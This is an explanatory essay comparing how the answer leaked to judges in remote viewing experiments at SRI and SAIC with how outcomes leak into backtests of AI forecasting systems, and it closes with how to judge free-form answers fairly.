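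For seven of the nine sites, the correct transcript got the highest rating, which equals the best result among the original judges. Of the 362,880 ways to pair nine transcripts with nine sites, only 37 have seven or more correct, so a result this good would occur by chance about once in 10,000 tries. Tart also used a method that accounts for the size of the ratings, and reported a probability below one in a billion. That figure must be too small, because even nine correct matches would occur by chance once in 362,880 tries.

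The judge gave 100 out of 100 to the correct transcripts for the radio telescope, the marina and two other sites, but only 20 to the correct one for a park. Puthoff and Targ wrote that the two unmatched transcripts didn't seem to correspond to any site. In Tart's table, however, one of them got 80 for a church, though its real target was a toll booth.

Marks objected that Tart knew the correct matches while editing. An editor who knows the matches may be more willing to cut a doubtful phrase when it does not fit the target, which would make the transcript look more accurate than it was. Marks also questioned the claim that the judge had seen nothing about the four published trials. Puthoff and Targ responded with another analysis that adjusted the odds of each match for the cues. The result was still highly significant, but Palmer could not find details of the analysis anywhere.

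Palmer thought Marks and Kammann's own rejudging had worse faults. They left out four trials, which made a real effect harder to detect. Those four were probably among the best matches, since researchers tend to publish their best examples. Even with Tart's judge, the result for the remaining five trials was much weaker, with a p-value of 0.025 according to Palmer and 0.005 in Tart's draft. Palmer also suspected that research psychologists recruited by skeptics might not have tried very hard. Tart had screened judges for skill but could be accused of the opposite bias.

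Puthoff and Targ also argued that cues to a judge can't explain what the viewer said. In one session, Price said the place "seems like it would be Hoover Tower", and it was. Their point is fair for that session, but Hoover Tower is a local landmark that Price might have guessed. To know how strong this evidence is, one would need to count how often Price named a place and was wrong.

Palmer proposed a cleaner test that would include all trials and use an editor who did not know the matches and motivated judges who did not know what the material was. When he wrote, nobody had rejudged the Hammid series.

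### Who knew the targets in Experiment One

SAIC's Experiment One, run in 1992, avoided the obvious faults of the SRI work. Its viewers lived in four states, far from anyone who knew the target. Utts used it as her worked example of a sound experiment, and Hyman saw no obvious flaw in it.

*Target and Sender Dependencies in Anomalous Cognition Experiments* (Lantz, Luke and May, 1994) describes the procedure. A coordinator in Menlo Park, California, drew the targets at random, put copies in numbered envelopes and mailed them to Nevin Lantz in Pennsylvania. At the agreed time, Lantz either looked at the target for 15 minutes and tried to "send" it, or did not look at it. The viewer drew for up to 15 minutes and faxed the result to Lantz, who mailed back a copy of the target. The viewer then sent the original drawing and the target copy to the coordinator, who removed the name, date and time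 from the responses before passing them to the judge.

The published paper states that the judge was blind because no other participant was ever present at the Menlo Park laboratory. But it also says that the coordinator, who had chosen the targets, was there. Utts missed this in her check. Under her rules, no one who knows the target may have contact with the judge, or access to the response, until the judging is over. She considered both rules satisfied because only Lantz and the viewers knew the answers.

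Richard Wiseman, a psychologist at the University of Hertfordshire, wanted to repeat the experiment and in 1996 asked Edwin May for details. Wanda Luke had been the coordinator, and May himself had been the judge. *Experiment One of the SAIC Remote Viewing Program*, by Wiseman and Milton, sets out the five accounts that resulted from the request.

| Account | Chose the targets | Handled returned targets | Handled the responses |
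|---|---|---|---|
| Published paper, 1994 | Luke | Luke | Luke |
| May, April 1996 | Luke | Nobody, as viewers kept them | Luke |
| SAIC team, August 1996 | Luke, DeGraff and Macgowan | Not mentioned | DeGraff |
| SAIC team, second version | DeGraff and Macgowan | DeGraff and Macgowan | Luke |
| SAIC team, April 1997 | DeGraff, Macgowan and a student | Not mentioned | Luke |

The differences between the accounts matter because someone who knows the target can mark a response without meaning to, for example by running a finger along the lines that fit. In the first three accounts, the person who prepared the responses for May had also helped choose the targets. In the April 1997 version, Luke knew which pack the target came from but not which item it was, and so could not have marked the responses in this way. May considered that version the most reliable because he had interviewed the people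 involved on videotape.

May's account of his own part also changed. He first said he had judged from the original drawings, which the viewers might still have had when they learned the answer. Later he said he had used the faxes, which the viewers had sent before any feedback. But he had also said that Luke compared the originals with the faxes to check for changes. In a reply to May's published response, Wiseman and Milton found it hard to see why anyone would make that check if the judge had used the faxes.

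The answer could also have leaked through conversation, since the staff who knew the targets worked a few meters from May's office and often spoke to him. He said that they never discussed experiments in progress, and argued that a chance remark could have helped only if the speaker knew which trial May was judging.

Wiseman and Milton suggested a vaguer influence. Suppose one picture in a pack, of a waterfall, was the target in five trials out of ten. Staff who had noticed might mention waterfalls slightly more often, and the judge might come to favor that picture without knowing why. Ranking it first every time would give five correct answers instead of the two expected by chance. This is possible, but nobody has any evidence that it happened.

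May also argued more generally that leakage should have helped with the video clips as much as with the photographs, yet the clips scored exactly at chance. Wiseman and Milton answered that staff who opened the returned envelopes would have seen the photographs but not what was on the unlabeled videotapes. They offered this explanation after the result was known. But May's argument also has a weakness, because the difference in scores between photographs and clips had a two-sided p-value of 0.08 and may have been due to chance.

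May also claimed that earlier studies had found handling marks to be harmless. In one of these, most of the 96 participants failed to use deliberate cues, but five used them to get 89% right, where chance would give 50%. Some people can therefore use such cues, though none of the studies tested the kind of mark at issue in Experiment One.

Wiseman and Milton agreed with May about one possible leak, through Lantz. He knew the targets in the "sending" trials and visited SAIC about three times a year. If he had given anything away, those trials should have scored higher than the ones where he didn't look at the target, but they did not.

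### Trials judged out of order

May judged the trials in random order, about ten at a time. J. E. Kennedy had pointed out in 1979 that this apparent precaution creates a leak when viewers learn the answer after each trial.

Wiseman and Milton use an imaginary experiment of three trials to explain the problem. In the first trial, the viewer draws something irrelevant and then learns that the target was a waterfall. The waterfall stays in the viewer's mind, so the viewer draws it in the second trial, where the target is a mountain. The viewer then draws the mountain in the third trial, where the target is a camel. The viewer has no ability, and a judge who takes the trials in order will score at chance.

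A judge who starts with the third trial sees a drawing of a mountain and probably misses the correct target, a camel. The judge then finds a mountain among the five candidates for the second trial, remembers the drawing and correctly picks the mountain. The waterfall drawn in the second trial lets the judge identify the first target in the same way. Both hits come from the viewer's memory of past targets.

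Fainter traces are the worry, since any judge would notice something so blatant. For example, a viewer who has just seen a coastal scene might draw slightly more water in the next trial. When trials are judged in random order, the later of any two is judged first half the time, so there would have been many chances for such traces to help.

May replied that the viewers never commented on earlier trials, that their drawings were clear enough to make the judging easy, and that he never used one trial to decide another. These points don't rule out an influence he was unaware of, and psychologists have good evidence that people can learn from cues they don't notice. Judging the trials in their original order would have removed the problem without any drawback.

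### How few trials a leak would have to affect

Wiseman and Milton showed that leaks were possible in Experiment One, but did not show that leaks caused its result. They thought the experiment was better run than many of its kind, and examined it closely because others had made strong public claims for it. But a small leak would have been enough to produce the result, as one can see from the ranks.

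Lantz and colleagues report a rank total of 265 for the 100 photograph trials and 300 for the 100 video trials, which sum to 565. The total expected by chance is 200 × 3 = 600, so the experiment beat chance by 35 points. Each rank has a standard deviation of √2, so the total has a standard deviation of √2 × √200 = 20. A one-sided p-value of 0.05 requires a result 1.645 standard deviations better than chance, or about 33 points.

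The experiment therefore reached significance by two points. Moving a target from fourth place to first lowers the total by three points. If a leak did that in one of the 200 trials, the total without it would have been 568, with a p-value of about 0.055. About 12 such leaks, in 6% of the trials, would produce the whole 35-point advantage.

The result is more robust for the photograph trials alone. Their total also beat chance by 35 points, but the standard deviation was only 14.1, so leaks would have to have moved four trials from fourth place to first for the result to lose significance. That is still only 4% of the trials, and the researchers decided to combine the viewers' results only after seeing the data.

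The same reasoning gives a different answer for the experiment that followed in 1993, almost certainly the one Utts lists as Experiment 10. May cited it as support because it used a different procedure and scored higher. Its effect size of 0.55 over 90 trials means the rankings were better than chance by a total of about 70 rank points. Without a leak, the result would be insignificant only if the leak had moved the target from fourth place to first in about 16 trials. Wiseman and Milton replied that a leak could have raised the scores there too, and that the brief published description did not rule one out. But they had not examined that experiment in detail, so their specific findings do little to weaken the program's strongest result.

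### Keeping a log

More generally, the written record became less reliable. The 1995 reviewers had relied on May for details missing from the reports, and some of what he told them conflicts with his later account. May explained that he had not at first given Wiseman's questions high priority because he expected to be a co-author of the resulting paper. But the final version of his account came from colleagues who had discussed it among themselves four years after the experiment, and people who remember little can easily talk each other into a shared mistake. May produced no documents from 1992 to support that version.

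The remedy is a log that staff fill in as they work. For every trial, it should record who chose the target, who saw it and when, who handled the response, which copy the judge used, when the judge scored it, and who was in contact with the judge during scoring.

To repair part of the damage, two referees of Wiseman and Milton's paper suggested that someone who did not know the targets copy the drawings onto clean sheets, leaving out any smudges, and that new blind judges score them in the original order. This would work only if someone had kept a record of that order.

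## How the answer leaks in tests of AI forecasters

Only a few people knew the target in a remote viewing trial, and a good log could have covered all of them. A backtest of an AI forecaster asks about past events, whose outcomes are usually widely published online. The answer can reach the model through the web pages it retrieves, the text it trained on, or sometimes the question itself. Researchers call this temporal leakage.

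### The claim of superhuman forecasting in 2024

In September 2024 the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, announced a forecasting bot named FiveThirtyNine. Phan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* that it did better than experienced human forecasters and about as well as crowds of them. The political forecaster Nate Silver had recently guessed that AI would need another "15 or 20" years to reach that level. The bot was simply OpenAI's model GPT-4o with a prompt that told it to search for news articles, weigh the reasons for and against, and settle on a probability.

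The evidence was a backtest on 177 events from Metaculus. The team assumed GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023 and let the bot read only articles published before a set date. The bot's accuracy was 87.7%, plus or minus 1.4 points, compared with 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. That 0.7-point lead amounts to about one question in 177, so one leaked answer could have produced it.

The Brier scores were just as close. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* (2026), a synthesis by Metaculus, gives 0.0952 for the crowd and 0.0999 for the bot, so the bot was slightly worse. The bot beat the crowd, with a score of 0.0934, only after the team rescaled the bot's probabilities, but not the crowd's, to correct for over- or underconfidence.

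Critics responded within days, many of them in the comments under *AI forecasting bots incoming*, a copy of the announcement on the forum LessWrong. Danny Halawi, who had built his own forecasting system, ran the team's code on 324 questions, all opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195, worse than the crowd's 0.141. The crowd also scored worse than in the original test, so the new questions were probably harder, which may explain part of the wider gap. One commenter wanted someone else to check the rerun before trusting it.

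FutureSearch's *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* criticized this claim and similar claims in three other papers. FutureSearch sells AI forecasting and admitted that a simple superhuman bot would make much of its work obsolete. The company thought it very unlikely that any AI forecaster working alone was yet close to the crowd's accuracy. Metaculus invited the team that made the claim to enter its bot in a live contest and offered to pay for the computing.

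In those contests, professional forecasters kept beating the best bots by clear margins through mid-2025, and the gap nearly closed only in 2026. The Center for AI Safety was about two years early, though much closer than Silver. Its backtest could not have settled the question, because critics soon found that later information could have got past both its safeguards.

### What a date-limited search lets through

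One critic tried the team's own example, a question on whether Israel would attack Iran before May 1, 2024. The critic searched Google for "Israel attack on Iran" and limited the results to pages from before October 2023. The first result was dated August 11, 2022, but its text included updates from April 19, 2024. Publishers often add to an article without changing its date. The bot's code read the publication date from hidden tags in the page, and those also gave 2022. The critic later found that the code also looked for tags recording the last update, but these help only when publishers fill them in correctly.

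Even if nobody edits the article, the page around it can change. Comments, advertisements and lists of related stories reflect the day the software downloads the page, so a report on an election campaign may appear beside a headline naming the winner.

Search engines also get dates wrong. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and limited the results to January through September of that year. One result was dated January 14 but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee did not announce until October.

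Search ranking is harder to fix because it can reveal later events even when every page is genuine. Today's search engines rank old pages with software trained on newer data. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020, they got results about US politics, although the date had no special political meaning until the Capitol riot of 2021. A search for "wuhan" limited to the time before the pandemic prominently returned the Wuhan Institute of Virology. Readers' later interest can also affect ranking. If Israel attacks Iran, old articles that predicted an attack will attract more readers and links than old articles that dismissed the idea, so a forecaster who reads the top ten results will see a selection skewed toward what happened. Paleka and colleagues strongly suspect this kind of leak but can't prove it from single searches, since a virology institute in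 Wuhan might have ranked well anyway.

El Lahib and colleagues (Association for Computational Linguistics, 2026) measured how often date limits fail. They audited 38,879 pages that searches had returned for 393 forecasting questions. The final version of the paper covers two search engines. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer. The audit covered about 99 pages per question, so a system that reads only the first few results would encounter fewer leaks than these figures suggest.

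On 93 questions, the Brier score was 0.108 with leaked pages and 0.242 without them. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so nearly all the apparent skill came from the leaks.

That difference of 0.134 is much larger than the gaps people argue about. In October 2025, superforecasters led the best language model on ForecastBench by 0.02 (0.081 against 0.101, where lower is better), according to *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say*. If each leak improves the score on its question by 0.134, leaks on 15% of the questions would lower a model's average by 0.02 and erase a lead of that size. This calculation is only rough, because the two question sets differ and a leak helps little on an easy question. ForecastBench itself is a live test and does not leak in this way.

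The same arithmetic applies to a more careful backtest. An AI system called AIA Forecaster scored 0.108 on two past rounds of ForecastBench, against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers looked for leaks and found them in 1.65% of search results. At that rate, a system that reads 20 results per question would meet at least one leak on 28% of questions if leaks fell at random. Leaks probably cluster on certain questions, which would make the true share smaller. But if a leak improves the score on a question by 0.134, leaks on about 2% of questions would account for the whole lead of 0.003.

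Software can discard every page that mentions later events, but Paleka and colleagues explain that this fix can also make the forecaster look better than it is. Suppose a publisher reported in March that a merger would fail, then updated the article in June to report that the merger had gone through. The filter discards the article, so the forecaster never sees the March version, which would have misled it. The remaining articles agree with the outcome more often than the news did at the time. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) points out that a language model used as the filter needs the same time limit as the forecaster.

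Databases can also leak the answer. In 2002 the energy company Enron drastically revised its earnings for 1998 to 2001, and many data services no longer show the original figures. A model asked to judge Enron "as of 2000" using one of those services would get numbers that nobody had then.

### Training data past the stated cutoff

Even without a search tool, a model in a backtest may know the outcome from its training. Testers usually try to prevent this by asking only about events after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its developer says it has no training data. But developers publish that date to warn users that answers may be out of date, and they don't guarantee that it is accurate. The date may also apply only to the main body of training text, and not to user feedback the developer collects later.

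Paleka and colleagues asked the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. It replied that there was no public record of a meeting, which fits its official cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly gave the date and place, November 15 in San Francisco. In October, newspapers had already discussed a November visit, so the model may have guessed.

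In a firmer example, Halawi found that GPT-4o could report that Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as speaker of the US House of Representatives. The change happened at the end of October 2023 and was the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. When a training cutoff is given only as a month, the actual date is uncertain by several weeks.

The instructions that a company adds to its product can leak answers too. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, although the model's own training cutoff was November 2024. It is safest to use only questions about events after the model's release date, since its developer can't have trained it on anything later. This leaves fewer questions, and the tester must still check any added instructions.

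A model does not have to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, treat a leaky forecast as a mixture of the honest forecast and the true outcome:

leaky forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome,

where w runs from 0 (no leak) to 1 (full memory of the answer). The leak shrinks the forecaster's error by a factor of 1 − w. Because the Brier score squares the error, the leak removes a share w(2 − w) of the honest score.

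Suppose a model would forecast 30% without leaked information, and the event happens. Its penalty, the squared error, would be 0.7² = 0.49. If a leak moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the penalty falls by three-quarters, to 0.35² = 0.1225. Moving it only 30% of the way (w = 0.3) still cuts the penalty by 51%. A leak of a given strength removes the same fraction of any penalty, so it helps most on questions where the model would otherwise have been badly wrong, and those are the questions that best separate good forecasters from poor ones.

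Zhang and Stadie checked this by planting leaks. They further trained two copies of a model on 95 million tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one). For one copy, the text included news-style documents that stated how forecasting questions had turned out. The other copy got the same documents without the outcomes. A single document improved the Brier score on its question by about 0.01, sixteen by about 0.04 and sixty-four by 0.063. The two copies scored about the same on questions with no planted documents. On the hardest questions, the leak helped less than the formula predicts.

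Training a model on past forecasting questions can create another leak. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that learns who won an election and then has to predict who will win the primaries, which it can infer from the later result. The SAIC judge could have done the same when he scored trials out of order.

### Questions that reveal their own answers

In 2021, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" was a reasonable forecasting question. In a backtest run in 2025, a forecaster who knows the date of the test can deduce the answer without reading anything about her health. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have been settled by 2025 only if she had died.

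Testers need questions with known answers, and some answers become known sooner than others. A question on whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036 can resolve early only as a yes, so a forecaster who knows that it has already resolved also knows the answer. Similarly, the judge at SRI could rule out a site because the viewer had already visited it. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one well-known set had resolved early in this way, and that at least 10% of another set were trivial for anyone who knew when they had resolved. Testers can avoid the problem by keeping only questions for which they could by now have confirmed any of the possible answers, but this shrinks an already small supply.

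Some testers have a language model write questions from old news reports, which creates a different bias because news reports mostly cover things that happened. One such question was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would think to ask that unless a body had been found there. The test's designers added versions of questions altered to have the opposite answer, but crude classifiers could still get more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions right. Paleka and colleagues estimate that over 90% of the questions in the set are too specific for anyone to have asked beforehand, though they call that judgment subjective.

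News reports also leave things out. If a company shuts down in early 2025, few later articles mention it, so the software is unlikely to write a question about its third-quarter revenue. In 2024 that would have been a good question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

### Looking for knowledge a model should not have

If leaks are hard to block, a tester might try to detect them afterward. The standard check compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, on the theory that a model with better scores on the earlier events must have memorized some of them.

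Zhang and Stadie tried this check on five leading models, using only questions that had resolved after the models' cutoffs, so it should have found no leaks. Four of the five still failed when the earlier questions were compared with the later ones, with gaps of up to 0.061. The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the world close to its cutoff and that knowledge gradually goes stale, just as someone who stopped reading the news in June would forecast July better than December.

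They also proved that asking more questions can't solve the problem. If a model scores 0.15 on events before its cutoff, those results can't show what it would have scored without the leak, which could be anything from 0.15 to 1. Performing equally well before and after the cutoff doesn't prove that a test is free of leaks either. *Test of Time* (2026) found that having a language model rewrite a benchmark's questions could make the drop in performance after the cutoff disappear.

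Zhang and Stadie use a better check, which looks for a sudden jump in a model's error at its training cutoff. Error rises gradually as knowledge goes stale, but it should jump at the date the model's memory of outcomes ends. They also compare the model with others that have no jump there, in case the questions became harder. On a set of programming problems where earlier work had documented leaks, the method flagged GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at their own cutoffs and at no other date.

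On forecasting questions, it flagged one model, GPT-5.5, which showed a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff when compared with forecasts that related OpenAI models had made before the events. Only 60 questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a jump of 0.034, which was not statistically significant. In the experiment with planted leaks, the same kind of estimate was about twice the true effect because the leaks also worsened the model's scores on later questions. The planted documents mostly reported that things had not happened, so the model began leaning toward "no" on those questions too. GPT-5.5's backtest scores are therefore suspect, but subtracting 0.078 from them would not be a reliable correction.

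The method found no significant leaks for GPT-5.4 or two Chinese models. But it could reliably detect only leaks of at least 0.05 to 0.11, several times the superforecasters' 0.02 lead over the best model in October 2025.

*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) takes a more direct approach, designed for finance. It uses the probability a model assigns to "up" or "down", as opposed to "unknown", to estimate how likely the model is to have memorized a company's result for a given period. It then examines whether the model's forecasts draw on this memory, since a model may have memorized an outcome and still not use it when forecasting from a news headline.

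### Remedies and what they cost

Telling a model to ignore what it knows, the easiest remedy, does not work. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* cites the experiment *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, which found a 52% gap in Brier score when models had to pretend not to know. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) also reports that such instructions fail, because models can't reliably tell when they learned something. It proposes software that splits a model's written reasoning into separate claims, checks when each became known, and makes the model try again using only the claims that pass. This catches leaks that appear in the reasoning, but a model could still raise its probability because of something it remembers and doesn't write down.

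The other remedies block different leaks.

| Remedy | Stops later web pages | Stops later training data | Stops self-revealing questions | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen archive of old pages | Yes | No | No | Somebody must have saved the pages at the time |
| Model trained only on older text | No | Yes | No | Expensive training and an outdated model |
| Replayed prediction markets | Yes | Only if the markets closed after training | Partly | Few usable questions |
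| Live test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weeks to years of waiting |

A frozen archive prevents updates and false dates, as long as someone recorded when each page was saved. It doesn't fix the ranking problem unless the search software is also old or very simple, and simple software finds worse material. Keeping a copy of every page the forecaster read also lets outsiders look for leaks themselves. These copies serve the same purpose as the log that Experiment One lacked.

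Training a model only on older text keeps it from memorizing the answers to questions about later events. Recent examples are DatedGPT, which researchers trained on text divided by year, and Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model limited to text up to 1930. Researchers can use such models to test whether a forecasting method works, but not to measure how good a current commercial model is, because a version of that model with a cutoff before every question in the test would be a different product.

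In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) combine a frozen archive with real prediction markets. They collected 18.3 million posts and comments from the discussion site Reddit, dated January 2024 to January 2026, and replayed closed markets from Polymarket. For each market they picked a date, usually shortly before the market closed, and the database returned only posts written before that date. All nine models were older than the markets, which prevented leaks from training. Each model made forecasts with and without the archive.

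Access to the archive improved the Brier score of eight of the nine models. The largest relative improvement was 23%, from 0.234 to 0.179. Access improved forecasts about sports and awards, where Reddit users discuss checkable facts, but worsened forecasts about entertainment. Most of the entertainment markets were about whether a certain song would reach number one. Nearly all such markets resolve to no, but the models moved away from that answer after reading excited posts from fans.

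The way Ye and colleagues chose their markets makes the improvement hard to interpret. They wanted markets that Reddit users had discussed, so they had a language model search the archive and rate how strongly the posts supported each side. They kept only markets with strong support for the outcome that occurred, then balanced the yes and no answers, which left 216 of the 3,427 resolved markets. This removed the markets where the posts strongly supported the wrong outcome, which are the ones where searching Reddit would harm forecasts most. The outcomes therefore influenced the test even though the models saw no posts from the future. Selecting markets without using the outcome, for example by keeping every market with at least 50 relevant posts, would avoid this.

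Replaying markets also saves less time than it seems to, because the tester still has to wait for events. A model trained through the summer of 2026 can be tested only on markets that closed later, and that requires an archive that runs past January 2026. The same archive can then be used for many models and many dates.

A live test avoids these problems because the answer does not exist when the forecaster commits to a number. *ForecastBench: A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) contrasts its benchmark with the static question sets of earlier work. Live tests are slow, however, so testers in a hurry end up with small samples. AIA Forecaster's developers also ran a live test on 64 markets in August 2025. The system scored about 0.100, but they acknowledged that the sample was too small to distinguish its performance from the market consensus. Even in a live test, a system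 can copy the market price, and a question may be nearly settled before forecasts are due.

Trading tests forecasters on events that haven't happened yet, so leaked answers can't explain their profits. Alexander met developers in 2026 who said their systems were making large profits, including one who reported beating the stock market by 25% and the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. Luck could still explain such profits, as Alexander concedes about the stock market result, and people whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about it.

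Leakage is the remote viewing failure that carries over most directly to AI, and it is probably worse there. Critics of Experiment One had to suppose there had been a chance remark or a finger mark on a drawing, while anyone can open a web page that leaks the answer and read it. Leakage can also be prevented more fully in AI tests. A remote viewing laboratory could protect the viewer's answer by selecting the target after the viewer had finished, but someone still had to keep the target from the judge. A live test needs no judge if it asks for a probability and the event has a clear outcome.

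Backtests are still a reasonable way to choose between two versions of a system, as long as both have the same training data and the same search tool, so that leaks help them about equally. *AI forecasting in 2026 what 11 analyses say* lists several systems that did well on live questions after their developers used backtests with strict cutoffs. But showing that a system matches the best human forecasters requires forecasts recorded before the events.

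## Judging free-form answers fairly

Remote viewers answered with sketches and pages of impressions. Much of what people want from AI systems is also free-form, such as a briefing on a supplier or a set of scenarios for an election. Someone has to judge how well these answers match what happened, and people judge this poorly when they think they know what an answer is supposed to match.

### Why a rich description fits many targets

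Suppose a viewer's transcript contains 40 statements, such as "something tall" or "people walking past", and each is true of one place in four. Any site will then match about ten of them. Someone standing at the target site with the transcript will notice those ten and find excuses for many of the other thirty, perhaps by deciding that "water" meant a drinking fountain. Because they don't check the transcript against other sites, they won't see that those match about as well.

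Subjective validation is the tendency to see a rich description as a striking match for whatever one believes it describes. According to Hyman, once people accept a description as a good match for one target, they find it almost impossible to see it as fitting another.

Marks and Kammann experienced this themselves when they tried to repeat the SRI experiments. After each session they visited the site with the viewer and were astonished by how well the description matched it. Marks later called the experience "compelling and direct and, on occasion, eerie". Their judge, a distinguished professor, compared the transcripts with the sites without knowing which belonged together, and was just as impressed by how well the best transcript fitted each site. The professor had no doubt that the viewers had strong abilities.

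But the professor had matched the transcripts to the wrong sites. The professor could not accept that any other pairing was possible, while the viewers thought the right one was obvious. The same transcripts gave the professor and the viewers what seemed like overwhelming evidence for different answers, so at least one set of striking matches was coincidence.

Hyman tells this story second-hand, and one judge's mistakes don't show how common the problem is. He also mentions other tests in which researchers paired descriptions with both true and false targets. In all the ones he knew of, people found the false pairings as compelling as the true ones, though he gives no figures.

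### Hyman's control

The most impressive stories about remote viewing come from uses outside the laboratory, without decoys. Utts describes a viewer who allegedly knew only that the target was a technical site in the United States. The viewer drew a microwave generator, gave its approximate size and said it had a "beam divergence angle of 30 degrees". May worked out afterwards that the description was 80% accurate and almost 70% of what the viewer said was reliable. Utts argues that such a case can count as evidence even though nobody can calculate the odds, provided the viewer had no ordinary way of knowing.

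May already knew the target when he made that calculation. To interpret his 80%, we would need to know how the same description scored against other targets, such as a radar station or a power plant. The 80% would be unremarkable if the radar station scored 75%, but hard to explain if it scored 10%. Hyman also points out that some viewers had worked in intelligence and could guess that their targets would be military, and that the people questioning them seemed to ask leading questions.

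Hyman proposed a control to supply the missing comparison. Half the time, the staff would give the viewer, the questioner and the judge a false target, and none of the three would know when. Consistently higher ratings for the true targets than for the false ones would be some evidence for remote viewing. Hyman predicted that, whatever the overall result, many of the false pairings would strike people as uncanny.

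Suppose judges rate how well descriptions match targets, from 0 to 10, for 20 true pairings and 20 false ones. If both groups average 7, the ratings show only how generous the judges are. If the true pairings average 7 and the false ones 4, the descriptions contain some information about the targets. Without the false pairings, an average of 7 for the true ones could mean either.

A supporter of remote viewing could object to a control that misleads the viewer about the target. *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* (Mumford, Rose and Goslin, 1995) notes a common belief that viewers need to learn the right answer afterwards, and a theory that they succeed by foreseeing that moment. If the theory were true, viewers who were later shown a false target would describe it instead of the true one, and the control would hide a real ability. The staff could avoid this by misleading only the judge and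 showing the viewer the true target.

Paul Smith, who defends remote viewing, raises a different objection in *Scraps & Crumbs*. He argues that blind matching works only with a small pool of targets, whereas an intelligence target could be anything in the world. He imagines a viewer who names the Eiffel Tower when the target is a missile launch gantry in California. The viewer is right about the metal lattice and the height, but a blind judge would go by the name and score a miss. Smith would let the judge see the true target and accept only matches that no reasonable person could doubt.

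A judge can't search the whole world, as Smith says, but the tester can show the judge the gantry beside four other military sites, and a description of a tall metal lattice should be enough to pick it out. Smith's alternative is much weaker, because the professor and the viewers were each sure that no reasonable person could doubt their matches. Smith replies that the sites in that experiment resembled each other, so it is weak evidence about truly unmistakable drawings. He may be right, but an unmistakable drawing would easily pass Hyman's control.

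### One judge for every session

The SAIC experiments used decoys, but May judged every free-form response himself. According to Hyman, May did this because he knew how each viewer expressed things. If a viewer talked about bridges, for example, May might know that this viewer used "bridge" for any object on water. A stranger would look for a picture with a bridge in it, while May would also consider the one with a boat.

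This is a sensible reason, and a judge's familiarity with the viewers can't produce a good score by itself. A judge who doesn't know the target will pick the right picture one time in five, whatever rule they use to interpret the drawings. Knowing the viewer's habits can only help the judge use information already in the response.

This arrangement is weak because every result depends on May, the only judge, having been truly blind to the targets, and information about them could have reached him in several ways. A subtle fault in his judging would also have carried over from one experiment to the next, so the six remote viewing experiments are not six independent confirmations. Mumford and colleagues call this "monomethod bias". They also considered whether May, rather than the viewers, had somehow caused the results. They thought this unlikely but said only a change of judges could rule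 it out.

Hyman suggested that the judge should not know which viewer had produced a response. He also argued that evidence that only one person can obtain will not persuade other scientists. May could have addressed both points by writing down his rules for each viewer in advance, including the one about bridges, and giving them to someone else to apply.

The choice of judge may affect the scores in other ways. In ganzfeld experiments, which are related to remote viewing, a receiver relaxes in a mildly altered state and tries to pick up an image. Hyman noted that ganzfeld researchers got their best results when receivers judged their own impressions, whereas remote viewing researchers did better with outside judges. He took this as a sign that the two groups might not be studying the same thing.

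SAIC also tried to limit the role of judgment. Experiment 4 was designed to reduce viewers' responses to a checklist of five features, each marked present or absent. The four pictures in a pack were coded the same way, as 00000, 01110, 10101 and 11011. Any two of these codes differ in at least three places, so a response with one mistake would still be closest to the right code. The viewers and an independent analyst both filled in the checklist, but neither the codes nor the usual ranking showed any effect.

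Mumford and colleagues cite work of this kind as a sign that remote viewing weakens when judges look for specific features. Experiment 4 is poor evidence for that, because the ordinary ranking failed too. With 40 trials, the 95% range for its effect size runs from about −0.38 to 0.24, which just includes the program's average of 0.23. All five viewers also worked on the same eight targets, so the trials provide less evidence than their number suggests.

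Hyman and Utts both wanted rejudging, and Hyman thought it had to come before any new experiments. In *Response to Ray Hyman's Report*, Utts (1995) broadly accepted his account of where they agreed. Mumford and colleagues noted that nobody had data on how often different judges reached the same decision. An intelligence agency would have needed these data, because two analysts who read a report differently might act on it differently.

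Nobody appears to have published an independent rejudging of the SAIC sessions. When Wiseman and Milton examined Experiment One in the late 1990s, they wrote only that a reanalysis "may be possible". The material may still exist, because May says in *Star Gate* that he has all the project's records, including raw data from many experiments. A success by new judges would have removed the worry about relying on May, but a failure would have been harder to interpret, since May could have said that the new judges didn't know the viewers. Hyman answered that if the ability is real, any conscientious blind judge should still beat chance.

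### When a yes-or-no question needs a judge

When an AI forecaster answers 80%, judges only have to decide whether the event happened. That is usually easy, but the wording of a question can make it a matter of opinion. In 2025 Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. In June he attended a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which many news outlets called a suit. Polymarket leaves disputed cases to a vote among holders of a digital token, and they voted No. The photographs were public, so the dispute was only about what counts as a suit, and someone who had predicted his outfit perfectly could still have lost.

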